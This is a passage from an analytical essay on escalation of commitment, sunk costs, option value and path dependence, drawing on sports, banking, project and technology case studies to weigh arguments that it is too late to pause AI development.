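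A better sign of bias is confidence that stays the same when one of the reasons for it fails. Confidence should fall unless new evidence strengthens another reason. Expo's projected loss grew by nearly $300 million. For the fair to still look like a good investment, either the government had expected regional benefits of at least that much all along, which would have made the fair look like an extraordinary bargain in 1978, or it had to raise its estimate of them as the losses grew. A sudden increase without new evidence about tourism or trade would suggest that supporters were adjusting their estimates to fit the decision.

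### Basketball players and bad loans

It is hard to tell from only two cases how much of the persistence came from bias. Researchers who can observe hundreds of similar decisions can judge this better, because they can compare large commitments with small ones.

The National Basketball Association (NBA) holds an annual draft, in which teams take turns choosing new players. A team that uses an early pick on a player gives up the chance to choose someone else and usually pays a higher salary. Once the season starts, the pick is a sunk cost, and the team should play whoever is best. In *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, Staw and Hoang (1995) studied players chosen in the first two rounds of the 1980 to 1986 drafts. Teams gave early picks more time on court and kept them longer, even after the analysis allowed for performance, injuries, trades and position.

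Each place earlier in the draft brought a player about 23 extra minutes on court in his second season and about 14 in his fifth, according to the summary in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* (Leeds, Leeds and Motomura, 2013). A player drafted 20 places earlier would therefore get about 460 more minutes in his second season, which is substantial because players rarely play more than 3,000 minutes in a season.

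Teams may have had good reasons for this. An early pick might have talents that the statistics don't measure, attract fans, or play for a weak team with no good substitute. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, tested such explanations on 229 players from the 1986 to 1991 drafts. They expected the effect to disappear, but it remained after they added measures of how good each player's substitutes were and an expert's pre-draft ranking of the players.

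They then predicted each player's performance from his record and draft place, and tested whether draft place still affected playing time after controlling for that prediction. It did, though about half as much. The effect fell from 14 minutes per place in the second season to 2 in the fifth, and was statistically significant only in the second and third seasons.

Leeds and colleagues found that a team's financial commitment to a player had little or no effect on playing time among 409 players drafted between 1995 and 2005. They compared players on either side of a threshold, such as the boundary between the first and second rounds. First-round players received guaranteed three-year contracts and second-round players did not, so a team's financial commitment fell sharply at that point, but playing time did not. However, few second-round players win a place on a team, and those who do may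 be unusually good, which would hide a bias towards first-round players. Comparing players near a threshold also gives little information about the gap between, say, the first pick and the tenth.

A later study of 465 players between 2013 and 2017 used salaries instead of draft order. Among players who performed equally well, those with higher pay got one or two extra minutes a game, according to the University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019). Salaries may reflect abilities that performance statistics miss, so this result is less convincing than Camerer and Weber's.

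The most likely explanation of all these results is a small bias that fades within about three seasons. Camerer and Weber point out that escalation in basketball is likely to be limited, because everyone can see how a player performs each night. Evidence about the dangers of a new technology is far more ambiguous, so a similar bias might last longer among the technology's developers.

Banks face a comparable decision when a borrower gets into trouble. A bank that expects a loss should set money aside for it (a provision) and eventually write the loan off. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that the departure of senior managers predicted both provisions and write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict departures, which counts against the idea that bad loans caused managers to leave.

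Staw and colleagues had expected this result, because new managers have no past decision to justify. Camerer and Weber suggest another explanation, that managers honestly disagree about loans. The manager who approved a loan presumably thought well of the borrower and may be slow to change that opinion, while a successor starts with a lower one. The same objection applies to two other field studies they discuss. In one, supervisors rated employees differently depending on whether they had hired them. In the other, entrepreneurs who had founded their businesses invested more than those who had bought theirs.

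Newcomers may also have their own motives. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, studied 79 changes of chief executive at Indian state-owned banks. These executives leave at a fixed retirement age, so poor results could not have caused the changes. In the new executive's first quarter, the ratio of provisions to income rose by 8.5 per cent. Lending fell by about 7 per cent during the year of the change, and share prices fell by 1.7 per cent around the announcement of the new executive's results.

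Sarkar and colleagues argue that investors would have welcomed an honest clean-up, so they conclude that the new executives were protecting themselves from blame for their predecessors' loans. But the extra provisions did contain information about later bad loans, so the executives were not just inventing losses. A new head of an AI company who paused development could also be correcting a predecessor's bias, avoiding future blame, or both.

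### How a low estimate makes a project hard to stop

Many large projects become hard to stop because someone understated their cost at the start. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, calls this "strategic misrepresentation", a deliberate distortion that helps a project win approval. He quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

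The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo had attributed the same overruns to honest optimism. Flyvbjerg disagreed because overruns have persisted for decades, and he thought experts making innocent mistakes would have learned from them by now. Kahneman and Lovallo doubted that people learn so reliably. After further discussions, Flyvbjerg and Kahneman agreed that optimism and deliberate distortion both cause overruns, and that distortion matters more when the stakes and political pressures are high.

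A low cost estimate, whatever its cause, can create a point after which finishing is the better choice. Camerer and Weber give the example of a film with a budget of $150 million and expected earnings of $200 million. Partway through, the studio has spent $200 million and learns that it needs another $85 million. If a half-made film is worthless, the studio should finish, because spending another $85 million should bring in $200 million. The studio will still lose money overall, but because the original forecast was wrong, not because it carried on.

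The same numbers show when the film passed the point of no return. The true cost was $285 million, so a studio that knew this would never have started. After it has spent *s*, the remaining cost is 285 − *s*. If cancelling would cost a further *K* in payments to actors and suppliers, finishing is better once

285 − *s* < 200 + *K*.

With no cancellation cost, the studio reaches this point after spending $85 million. If the cancellation cost *K* is $40 million, the studio reaches it after spending $45 million, less than a sixth of the film's true cost. A producer who hides the overrun until then and signs contracts early can give the studio a sound argument for finishing a film it should never have begun. A "too late" argument can therefore be correct even when the person making it is to blame for the situation.

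### How often software projects escalate

Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed information systems auditors about projects that had escalated and, for comparison, projects that had not. The results suggest that 30 to 40 per cent of software projects escalate to some degree. Those that escalated performed worse on budget, schedule and implementation. The auditors themselves judged whether continuing a project had been unwarranted. They had less reason than the managers to defend it, but they were judging in hindsight, and a bad result can make an earlier decision seem more foolish than it was.

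Keil and colleagues then compared how well four theories distinguished the escalated projects from the rest. Nearness to completion was the best predictor, as in Garland and Conlon's experiments, and correctly classified over 70 per cent of both groups.

Organisations can also escalate without the person in charge knowing that anything is wrong. The "mum effect", as Keil and colleagues call it, occurs when staff conceal bad news from their superiors. The "deaf effect" occurs when superiors hear the news but ignore it or give it too little weight. Laboratory experiments usually rule out the mum effect, because the experimenter tells each participant how badly the project is doing.

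### How organisations manage to stop

In 1992 California's Department of Social Services began work on a statewide computer system for child support. Lockheed Martin won a contract worth $75.5 million and was due to finish by September 1995. The project went over budget and political disputes broke out, but the state's Department of Information Technology carried on as if nothing were wrong.

In January 1997 an independent firm reported that the project's problems would probably never be solved, according to *Cutting Your Losses*, an article about how organisations get out of failing projects. In April a state assembly committee asked in its own report how bad a project had to become before California's chief information officer considered ending it. The chief information officer, John Thomas Flynn, cancelled the system that November. By then the state had spent $100 million directly, and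 estimates of the final cost ran as high as $345 million.

The independent firm and the assembly committee probably helped California to stop. The firm had not chosen the project, so it had no earlier decision to defend, and the committee then made it awkward for officials to ignore the firm's assessment. Even so, California took ten months after the firm's report to cancel the project.

LILCO's managers had already heard plenty of bad news about Shoreham, but closing the plant threatened the company's survival. They gave it up once the state had offered terms on which LILCO could survive. An AI company that keeps going only because it fears its competitors is more like LILCO. Another report on the dangers of AI might not persuade it to pause, but an agreement that also bound its competitors would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing.

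Staw and Ross recommended limiting escalation by reducing the risks of failure, but Dunegan and colleagues tested this at a working organisation and found no support for it. LILCO's exit is therefore weak evidence that compensation generally helps organisations to stop.

### Why failed cases can mislead

Researchers have mostly studied persistence in projects that went badly. Ross and Staw chose Expo because its losses made it a clear example of escalation. *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?* (Keil and Mähring, 2010) draws on data collected over 16 years about hundreds of information technology projects, all of which had escalated. These cases help explain how escalation happens, but they cannot show how often persistence succeeds, because they would seldom include a project that recovered after bad news.

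Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 projects receive bad news, and 40 are cancelled while 60 continue. Of those that continue, 40 recover and 20 fail. Someone who studies only the failures will find 20 organisations that persisted and regretted it, even though persistence worked two times out of three. The cancellations are harder to judge because nobody knows how many of those projects would have recovered.

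Publicity also distorts impressions of how common runaway software projects are, but people disagree about the direction. Keil, Mann and Rai describe one view that such projects are rare but conspicuous, and another that companies hide most of their failures. Their survey helps here because it includes projects that did not escalate. However, they counted a continued project as escalated only if an auditor thought continuing was unwarranted, so the survey cannot show how often managers were right to continue after bad news.

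This problem affects the basketball and bank studies less, since their players and banks were not selected for commitments that had gone wrong. But those studies cover decisions that organisations make repeatedly, such as how long to play someone or when to write off a loan. Nobody has a comparable sample of decisions about whether to halt an entire technology.

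## When carrying on is the right decision

Economists have a simple rule for projects in trouble: ignore past spending, and compare what each option will bring in and cost from now on. Suppose an organisation has already spent *S* on a project. Finishing would cost a further *c* and bring in *B*. Leaving would cost *K*, for things like penalties to contractors, and bring in *R* from selling whatever the organisation can salvage. Over the project's whole life, the organisation ends up with *B* − *c* − *S* if it finishes and *R* − *K* − *S* if it leaves. The past spending *S* is the same in both, so it cancels out, and the organisation should finish if

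*B* − *c* > *R* − *K*.

In practice all four amounts are uncertain, so the organisation has to use expected values.

The cost of leaving, *K*, can be very large. When the consultancy Accenture decided to leave a project to build electronic records for Britain's National Health Service, it faced possible penalties of about £1 billion, according to Helga Drummond's lecture *Knee Deep in the Big Muddy* (2015).

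Gwern Branwen's *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a mouse experiment that separated past investment from future value. Maestripieri and Alleva (1991) introduced a male intruder to mothers that had been nursing for eight days. Some mothers had nursed eight pups and still had them, some had nursed four, and some had nursed eight until the experimenters took four away a few hours before the test. Mothers with eight pups defended them most fiercely. Mothers with four defended them about equally, whether they had nursed four or eight, so their past effort made no visible difference.

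### Errors and dilemmas

When a company puts more money into a new product after a year of poor sales, the spending alone doesn't show whether the decision is a mistake. If customers have tried the product and disliked it, the extra money is probably a mistake. If the company launched the product in a recession, when sales fell generally, another year may be a reasonable test.

In *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, Bowen (1987) treats such cases as dilemmas and theorises that managers often persist because their feedback is too ambiguous to show whether the project has failed, which is different from ignoring clear evidence of failure. In *Contrasting Perspectives on Rationality and the Analysis of Performance Outcomes*, Bowen discusses the argument that findings of managerial error may be artefacts of researchers' assumptions.

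Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) tested Bowen's theory by asking people to allocate money repeatedly to marketing a software product. Early results were clear for some participants and ambiguous for others, and then everyone received bad results. Only the participants whose early results had been ambiguous escalated. The theory predicts this pattern, but bias could also produce it, since people can more easily believe what suits them when results are ambiguous.

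### Cheap to finish

The simplest reason to persist is that little of the cost remains. In 1961 the oil company BP and the entrepreneur Nelson Bunker Hunt had been drilling in the Libyan desert for seven years without success. As Drummond tells it, the crew had orders to stop, but the rig superintendent drilled another ten feet for luck and struck one of the world's largest oil fields. With the rig already in place, ten more feet cost very little, so the gamble was sensible even if success was unlikely, though the strike does not show that the previous seven years of drilling were a good bet.

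Someone can also deliberately make a project cheap to finish, like the film producer who hides an overrun. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed. The executive expected that "no one in their right mind will stop us" once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground. Arkes and Blumer called this reasoning irrational, but they overlooked that finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one.

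Managers often misjudge how much work remains. Drummond warns that a project may be 90 per cent complete with the hardest part still to come, especially if the remaining work needs new technology. Her example is TAURUS, a computer project led by the London Stock Exchange. Three years into construction, independent consultants found that nobody had yet designed the operating system.

### Keeping a choice open

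Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), a textbook on investments that firms cannot easily reverse.

Suppose a power plant will lose 2 over the coming year. After that, electricity prices will be either high, which would make the plant worth 10, or low, which would make it worth −12, and the two are equally likely. Closing the plant costs nothing but is permanent. An owner who closes it today gets 0. An owner who commits to running it whatever happens can expect

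−2 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 12 = −3.

An owner who runs the plant for one more year, and then closes it if prices are low, can expect −2 + ½ × 10 = 3. Waiting is the best plan, even though the plant is losing money and running it permanently would be worse than closing it at once. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the plant will instead be worth either 20 or −22, the average is unchanged, but the value of waiting rises from 3 to 8.

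In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that people who seem to honour sunk costs are often behaving rationally. In a 2007 version, which Branwen quotes, they use option value to explain why American utilities were so slow to give up unprofitable nuclear plants. Restarting a closed reactor is extremely expensive and energy prices vary widely, so a utility might sensibly keep a plant that was losing money. This explanation fits finished plants better than unfinished ones like Shoreham, where keeping the option open can mean paying for more construction. Many state regulators also refused to let utilities recover their full construction costs, on the grounds that the utilities had mismanaged the projects.

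Sometimes an organisation can keep its options open without carrying on. After the financial crisis of 2008, Drummond says, many construction firms mothballed half-built blocks of flats until prices recovered to a level they had chosen in advance. She adds that pulling out can destroy options that are easy to overlook. A company that sells an oil field, for instance, also gives up the right to explore for gas there.

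Option value therefore favours the course that is easier to reverse. For AI, that would often be a pause, because a developer can restart a training run but cannot recall a model after thieves have copied it. People who share wolajacy's fear that investors would not return after a pause will think one much harder to reverse.

### What past spending reveals

Past spending is irrelevant as a cost, but the organisation may have learned something about the project from it. For example, when someone searches ten boxes for a document that is certainly in one of them, each empty box is a reason to continue because it raises the chance that the next box holds the document. That chance rises from 10 per cent at the first box to 100 per cent at the last.

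Drilling for oil often works the other way. Suppose a field is equally likely to be good or barren, and each well in a good field has a 40 per cent chance of striking oil. The first well then has a 20 per cent chance of success. Each dry well makes it more likely that the field is barren, so the chance for the next well falls to 15 per cent after one dry well, about 11 per cent after two and about 7 per cent after three. McAfee and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why participants in a drilling experiment by Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) were so quick to cut their investment. The amount already spent is irrelevant to the decision only in the special case where the chance of success stays the same however much the firm has spent.

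Past spending can also substitute for forgotten information. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, model an investor who pays for a project in two stages and may have forgotten the original forecast by the second. A large first payment suggests that the investor once thought highly of the project, which is some evidence that it is worth finishing. Organisations also lose such information when staff leave. But the argument is weak for a company that still has its original forecasts, since it can check whether they came true.

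Past spending can also matter when money or time is limited, because it leaves less for the alternatives. A firm that has used most of its budget on one project may not have enough left to complete another. Someone close to retirement has less time to benefit from learning a new line of work. AI companies that can still raise billions are less constrained in this way.

### Reputation and trust

A reputation for finishing projects can be valuable. McAfee and colleagues argue that partners put more effort into a joint project when they expect the others to stay, so everyone may gain if each is known to persist a little past the point where continuing benefits them. But they also describe managers who continue bad projects to hide their own mistakes, which protects the manager's reputation without helping the organisation.

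*Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) tested whether people trust those who escalate. In the first experiment, 429 American adults read about a chief executive whose company had finished 90 per cent of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Participants who read that the executive completed the product gave higher ratings for integrity (*d* = 0.41) and benevolence (*d* = 0.40) than those who read that the executive cut the company's losses. The difference in perceived ability was smaller and not quite statistically significant. Participants also thought the executive who escalated was funnier, so part of the effect may have been a general good impression.

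The second experiment used money. Each of 602 participants received a small bonus and could send any part of it to another player, who had supposedly faced the chief executive's decision. The experimenters tripled whatever a participant sent, and the other player decided how much to give back. Participants sent 60 per cent of their bonus to players who had escalated and 47 per cent to players who had not. (The other players were fictitious.)

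In the third experiment, 1,589 people made the chief executive's decision themselves and then chose how much of the tripled money to return. Those who escalated returned 35 per cent and the others 31 per cent, so escalating was a weak sign of trustworthiness. Participants were no more likely to escalate when they knew that others would see their choice. The sums were small, and more than 40 per cent of the people recruited failed the comprehension checks, so it is hard to say how far the result would apply in a boardroom.

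In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers who escalated as more competent, warm and confident. The pattern reversed when nothing had been invested earlier, so observers were apparently rewarding people for honouring sunk costs, not simply for spending money.

The forward-looking rule gives different answers depending on whose costs and benefits it includes. If finishing a product will lose a company £5 million but add £200,000 to the chief executive's future earnings, carrying on is right for the chief executive but not for the company. A company's interests can likewise differ from everyone else's. An AI company may win investors' trust by carrying on, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on people who own none of its shares.

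Concern for outsiders might restrain people from continuing, but the evidence is inconsistent. Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020) found a smaller sunk-cost effect when continuing would harm others, but did not replicate the difference in their second experiment. Dorison and colleagues recommend that organisations let people withdraw without losing face and, ideally, credit them for weighing costs and benefits properly.

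### Bias or incentives

If managers benefit from persisting, then some of what looks like a psychological bias may be a response to incentives. Branwen goes further, arguing that convincing examples of sunk-cost errors come mostly from organisations, and that competition and other non-psychological forces probably cause them. Britain and France kept funding the supersonic airliner Concorde although it had poor commercial prospects. In Branwen's view, this was a loss for the two countries but not for the politicians and officials involved, who had their own reasons to keep it going.

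He also doubts that much of the field evidence shows real harm. Staw and Hoang, for example, did not show that basketball teams lost games by giving early draft picks more time on court.

The best reply is *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025), a study of company takeovers. Some companies buy others with a fixed number of their own shares. If the stock market rises between signing and completion, those shares are worth more, so the purchase costs more in dollars even though the buyer has made no new decision. Guenzel compared takeovers from the same year with different market movements over that period. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these chance cost increases made buyers 8 to 9 per cent less likely to sell the acquired business later.

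A rising market might also have made companies keep their acquisitions for a reason other than the higher cost. Guenzel checked this in a 2020 version of the paper, which covers 558 takeovers, by looking at deals that fixed the price in dollars, so that market movements could not change the cost. In those deals, market movements did not predict later sales. He also estimated that between the date when a company would have sold without the cost increase and the date when it did sell, its shares returned 3.8 per cent less than expected on average, mostly where the acquired business made up a large part of the company.

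Guenzel concludes that executives were not simply protecting their careers, because a chance cost increase carries no information about their skill. That conclusion may be too quick, because observers in the trust experiments rewarded people for persisting. Between 50 and 70 per cent of the effect also remained after the chief executive who made the purchase had left, which is hard to explain by one person's attachment to a past decision. Guenzel shows that sunk costs influence large companies, but Branwen could still be right that incentives matter more.

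The two explanations call for different remedies. Replacing a biased chief executive will not help much if competition or the board pushes the successor to make the same decisions. Incentives can also defeat a remedy. Branwen describes a study by McNamara and colleagues (2002) of a bank that tried to curb escalation by monitoring risky loans more closely or moving them to different staff. Some lending officers avoided this by not reporting that a borrower had become riskier, and the bank's lending to those borrowers grew by more than 30 per cent on average. Branwen thinks the policy still seems to have done more good than harm.

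### Quitting too early

People can also give up too soon. Drummond cites experiments by Chip Heath (1995) in which people cut their investment as they approached the limit of a budget, even when continuing was worthwhile. As with the film that went over budget, reaching the limit shows that the original estimate was wrong, but not that finishing would cost more than it brings in.

Knowing about the sunk-cost fallacy may make this mistake more likely. Branwen cites a survey in which Braverman and Blumenthal-Barby (2012) asked 389 health care providers to recommend treatments for hypothetical patients. The providers showed no sunk-cost effect and, if anything, overcompensated. Branwen also quotes people who abandon one half-finished project after another, because they have learned to ignore what they have already put in and a new idea always looks better than finishing the old one.

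Famous cases of persistence don't show how common this error is. McAfee and colleagues point to Jeff Bezos, who carried on when Amazon's losses reached $1.4 billion in 2001. Such stories have the opposite problem from Expo and Shoreham, because few people write about founders who persisted just as stubbornly and went bankrupt.

Drummond still recommends setting limits in advance, because in experiments people who had to state a limit publicly invested least. A limit works best when reaching it gives information about the project. A rule that halted AI training on a fixed date would be easy to enforce, but the date wouldn't indicate whether the models had become dangerous.

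### Now or never

People who say it is too late to stop often point out that stopping gets more expensive every year. Whether this is a reason to continue depends on what they would do next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping today would cost 10. Another year of going on would do 4 of expected harm, and stopping at the end of it would cost 15, because more people would by then depend on the technology. The plans compare as follows:

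| Plan | Harm before stopping | Cost of stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop in a year | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Stop in a year, after preparing | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Never stop | all future harm | 0 | unknown |

Without preparation, stopping in a year is the worst way to stop. The rising harm from stopping is a reason to stop now or never. Never stopping is better than stopping now only if its total expected harm is below 10. If continuing does 4 of harm every year, the total passes 10 midway through the third year, so anyone who recommends never stopping has to explain why the harm would end or shrink before then.

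Whether stopping now would do more harm than going on depends on what "going on" means. It can mean stopping next year or never stopping, and the fair comparison is with whichever is less harmful. Showing that stopping now is less harmful than stopping in a year is not enough, because never stopping might be less harmful than either. Nor is it enough to show that stopping does more harm than it used to, because going on might do even more.

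Preparation can make delay the better choice. If a year's work on an agreement with rivals, or on ways to check that everyone has stopped, would cut the harm from stopping later from 15 to 3, then delay does 7 in total harm, including 4 during the year, compared with 10 for stopping now. More generally, delay is better when the harm from stopping later plus the harm done in the meantime is less than the harm from stopping now. Here, the harm from stopping later has to be below 6.

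Preparation may fail, however. Let *q* be the probability that it succeeds, and suppose that if it fails, stopping will still cost 15. The expected total for stopping in a year is then

4 + 3*q* + 15(1 − *q*) = 19 − 12*q*,

which is below 10 only if *q* is above 75 per cent. Someone who wants to prepare first and stop later therefore needs to be fairly confident that the preparation will work, and needs to start it now. A developer that promises to stop in a year and does nothing to prepare will find that stopping costs 15 instead of 10. Never stopping will then look better than it does today, partly because of the developer's own delay.

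## Path dependence and lock-in

A developer that delays stopping, and then finds it harder to stop, has changed its own options. This is path dependence in the broad sense, which covers almost everything people do. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that everyone inherits skills, laws, customs and grudges, and that this broad idea is as old as economics.

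Economic historians use a narrower definition. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including accidents, can have an important influence on where it ends up. Many processes do not meet this condition. A cup of tea cools to room temperature however hot it was at first, and the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses approaches a half whatever the first ten tosses were.

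A "too late" argument needs only the broad sense, since a single event, such as the theft of a model, can permanently remove an option. The narrower sense helps explain how small events can have large, lasting effects.

### Increasing returns

The usual cause is increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive as more people take it. David illustrates this with an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. Suppose the urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3, and after a second red the probability is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore

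1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4,

which is twice what a fair coin would give. The fourth draw is then red with probability 4/5. In the long run the share of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and the early draws have the most influence on where.

Neither colour takes over this simple urn completely, because the leader's advantage grows too slowly. If the chance of drawing a colour is instead proportional to the square of its number of balls, the probability of another red is 4/5 after one red draw, 9/10 after two and 16/17 after three. One colour's share then approaches 100 per cent, though nobody can predict which colour it will be.

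*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) applied the idea to people choosing between two technologies. In its example, technology A is worth 10 to its first user, and its value rises by 1 for every ten people already using it. Technology B is worth only 4 to its first user, but its value rises by 3 for every ten users.

| Other people using it | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
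|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to each user | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Value of B to each user | 4 | 13 | 22 | 34 |

The first person chooses A, which makes A even more attractive to the second, and so on. Once 101 people use A, each gets 20, although each would get 34 if they all used B. They are locked in because anyone who moves to B alone drops from 20 to 4. But if 61 people moved together, each would get 22, and the other 40 would want to follow. A pause is similar if it would hurt any company that paused alone but not a large enough group that paused together.

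Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reply in *Path Dependence* that markets can escape this trap. An owner of B, such as a patent holder, can pay early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. If each user's value is fixed when they join, 100 users get a total of 1,450 from A or 1,750 from B, so B's owner can outbid A's. (Their 1995 paper gives 2,090 for B, but that counts eleven groups of ten users.) Users who expect B to become popular may also choose it without being paid. Arthur's result therefore depends on users who cannot look ahead and on technologies that nobody has an interest in promoting.

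### The QWERTY keyboard

David's own example was the typewriter. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, built a machine in the 1860s whose typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, jammed when they rose in quick succession. He rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and the gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon sold typewriters that had no typebars and used other layouts, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

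David's explanation was that offices wanted machines typists already knew how to use, and typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keyboard on a new machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David thought the industry had chosen "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists switched to a layout patented by August Dvorak, and the gain in speed covered the cost of retraining within ten days.

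Liebowitz and Margolis found the Navy's report and described it in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak's layout improved from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 typists who received more training on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. This counted some of the QWERTY typists' early progress as starting speed. The averaging alone cut their measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and he reportedly ran the experiment himself.

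A later government study by Earle Strong reached the opposite conclusion and recommended against switching to Dvorak. Ten typists practised on the Dvorak layout for four hours a day and took more than 25 days to regain their old speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster.

Strong tested only twenty typists, and his question was whether to retrain people who already knew QWERTY. If QWERTY had locked them in, we would expect the answer to be no. His study is therefore better evidence that switching would have been a mistake than that QWERTY was the best layout to start with. Testing beginners would compare the layouts more fairly, but Dvorak's own studies of beginners compared pupils of different ages at different schools.

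In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that QWERTY was not an accident. Sholes's machine jammed when neighbouring typebars rose one after the other, so he needed to put letters that seldom occur together on neighbouring typebars. In the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring typebars occur together 146 times with QWERTY and would do so 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Galbraith and Kay also doubt that QWERTY's survival is path-dependent, because computer users can change their layout with free software and hardly any do.

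They are persuasive about the origin of QWERTY, but their doubt about path dependence goes too far. Computers have no typebars, and someone designing a computer keyboard from scratch probably wouldn't arrive at Sholes's arrangement. The keyboard's history still explains its layout, even if the layout slows typists very little.

### When a bad path is an avoidable error

A couple buy a house beside a field, and five years later the council builds a motorway across the field. They regret the purchase, but moving would be expensive. Buying the house was a mistake if the council had already published its plans and a similar house was for sale elsewhere, but not if nobody could have foreseen the motorway.

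Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence along these lines:

| Degree | What happened |
|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects, but no other choice would have been better |
| Second | Another choice would have been better, but nobody could have known that at the time |
| Third | People could have known of a better choice and made it, but did not |

Only third-degree path dependence implies an avoidable error, which requires a better choice to have been feasible "now or at some time in the past". The timing matters for policy because people should take the better choice if it is still available, but if it has gone, as Liebowitz and Margolis note, the lost opportunity matters only for judging what went wrong.

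People who say it is too late to pause AI claim that a better option once existed and is now gone. Failing to stop was an avoidable error if developers could have recognised at the time that stopping was better, and bad luck if they could not. Neither finding proves that the option is gone. Even proof that a pause in 2023 would have been wise would not show that a pause in 2026 would be harmful.

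David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, rejected the division of path dependence into three degrees because he thought it was of limited use to historians and misleading for policy. He also argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. He and his critics therefore agree that a lasting effect of history need not be harmful.

One reason to doubt the scheme is how it counts the cost of coordination. Liebowitz and Margolis say that if getting everyone to switch would cost more than the switch is worth, then no better choice was really available. This makes sense as accounting, but by that standard nearly every lock-in that survives is reasonable. The scheme also treats the cost of coordination as fixed, even though diplomats, standards bodies and industry associations exist largely to reduce it.

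Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable lock-in is rare in markets, and home video recorders are their best example. Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975, with tapes that lasted one hour. The rival VHS format reached American shops two years later with a four-hour machine, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. Betamax lost its early lead because customers wanted to record whole films and football games.

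Bad paths may be harder to escape in law and government than in markets. Markets can escape them when someone can profit from leading the change, but citizens can't sign an enforceable contract that pays a despot to leave. An international pause on AI would face a similar difficulty. Nobody would own it, and many of the people it might protect, including those not yet born, have no way to pay for it.

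### Light-water reactors

Governments played a large part in one of the best-known cases of technological lock-in. Like Shoreham, most nuclear power stations were built with light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

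*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) traces the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and developed it heavily for submarines. Submarines need compact reactors, whereas electricity companies care more about cost. But when the American government wanted a civilian power station in the 1950s, light water was the design its engineers knew best. The government was also competing for prestige with the Soviet Union, which had connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and with Britain, which opened a much larger gas-cooled station in 1956. This left little time to develop and compare several designs.

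Experience then strengthened the early lead. With every light-water reactor, engineers learned how to build the next one more cheaply, and buyers became less uncertain about what they were getting. A buyer could reasonably prefer a mediocre design with a track record to a promising design without one. France had built its own gas-cooled reactors, but switched to light water around 1970.

It is hard to show that light water was the worse technology. Nobody built heavy-water or gas-cooled reactors in the same numbers, so nobody knows how cheap they would have become. Liebowitz and Margolis call such claims "hypothetical path dependence" and object that no evidence could prove or refute them. Their objection is too strong, because engineers can make rough estimates from the reactors other countries built. Canada stayed with heavy water and Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades, which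 also shows that a determined government could keep to a different path.

Cowan's case is good evidence that a military decision can shape a civilian industry for generations, but weaker evidence of an avoidable error. The Navy's choice made sense for its submarines, and civilian buyers had reasons to follow it. The closest parallel for AI is rivalry, which can lead governments to back whichever technology is ready first.

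### Lock-in inside organisations

Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch applied these ideas to single organisations in *Organizational Path Dependence* (2009). They describe three phases. At first, managers have a wide but not unlimited choice. Then a decision or event sets off a self-reinforcing process that narrows their options. Finally, one pattern becomes so dominant that the organisation can hardly depart from it, even when better alternatives appear.

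Four mechanisms can drive path dependence. People who follow the same rules find it easier to work together, which Sydow and colleagues call a coordination effect. Complementarity means that activities are worth more in combination, as when a laboratory's software suits its chips. Staff also get better at what they do often, and they adopt practices they expect others to adopt.

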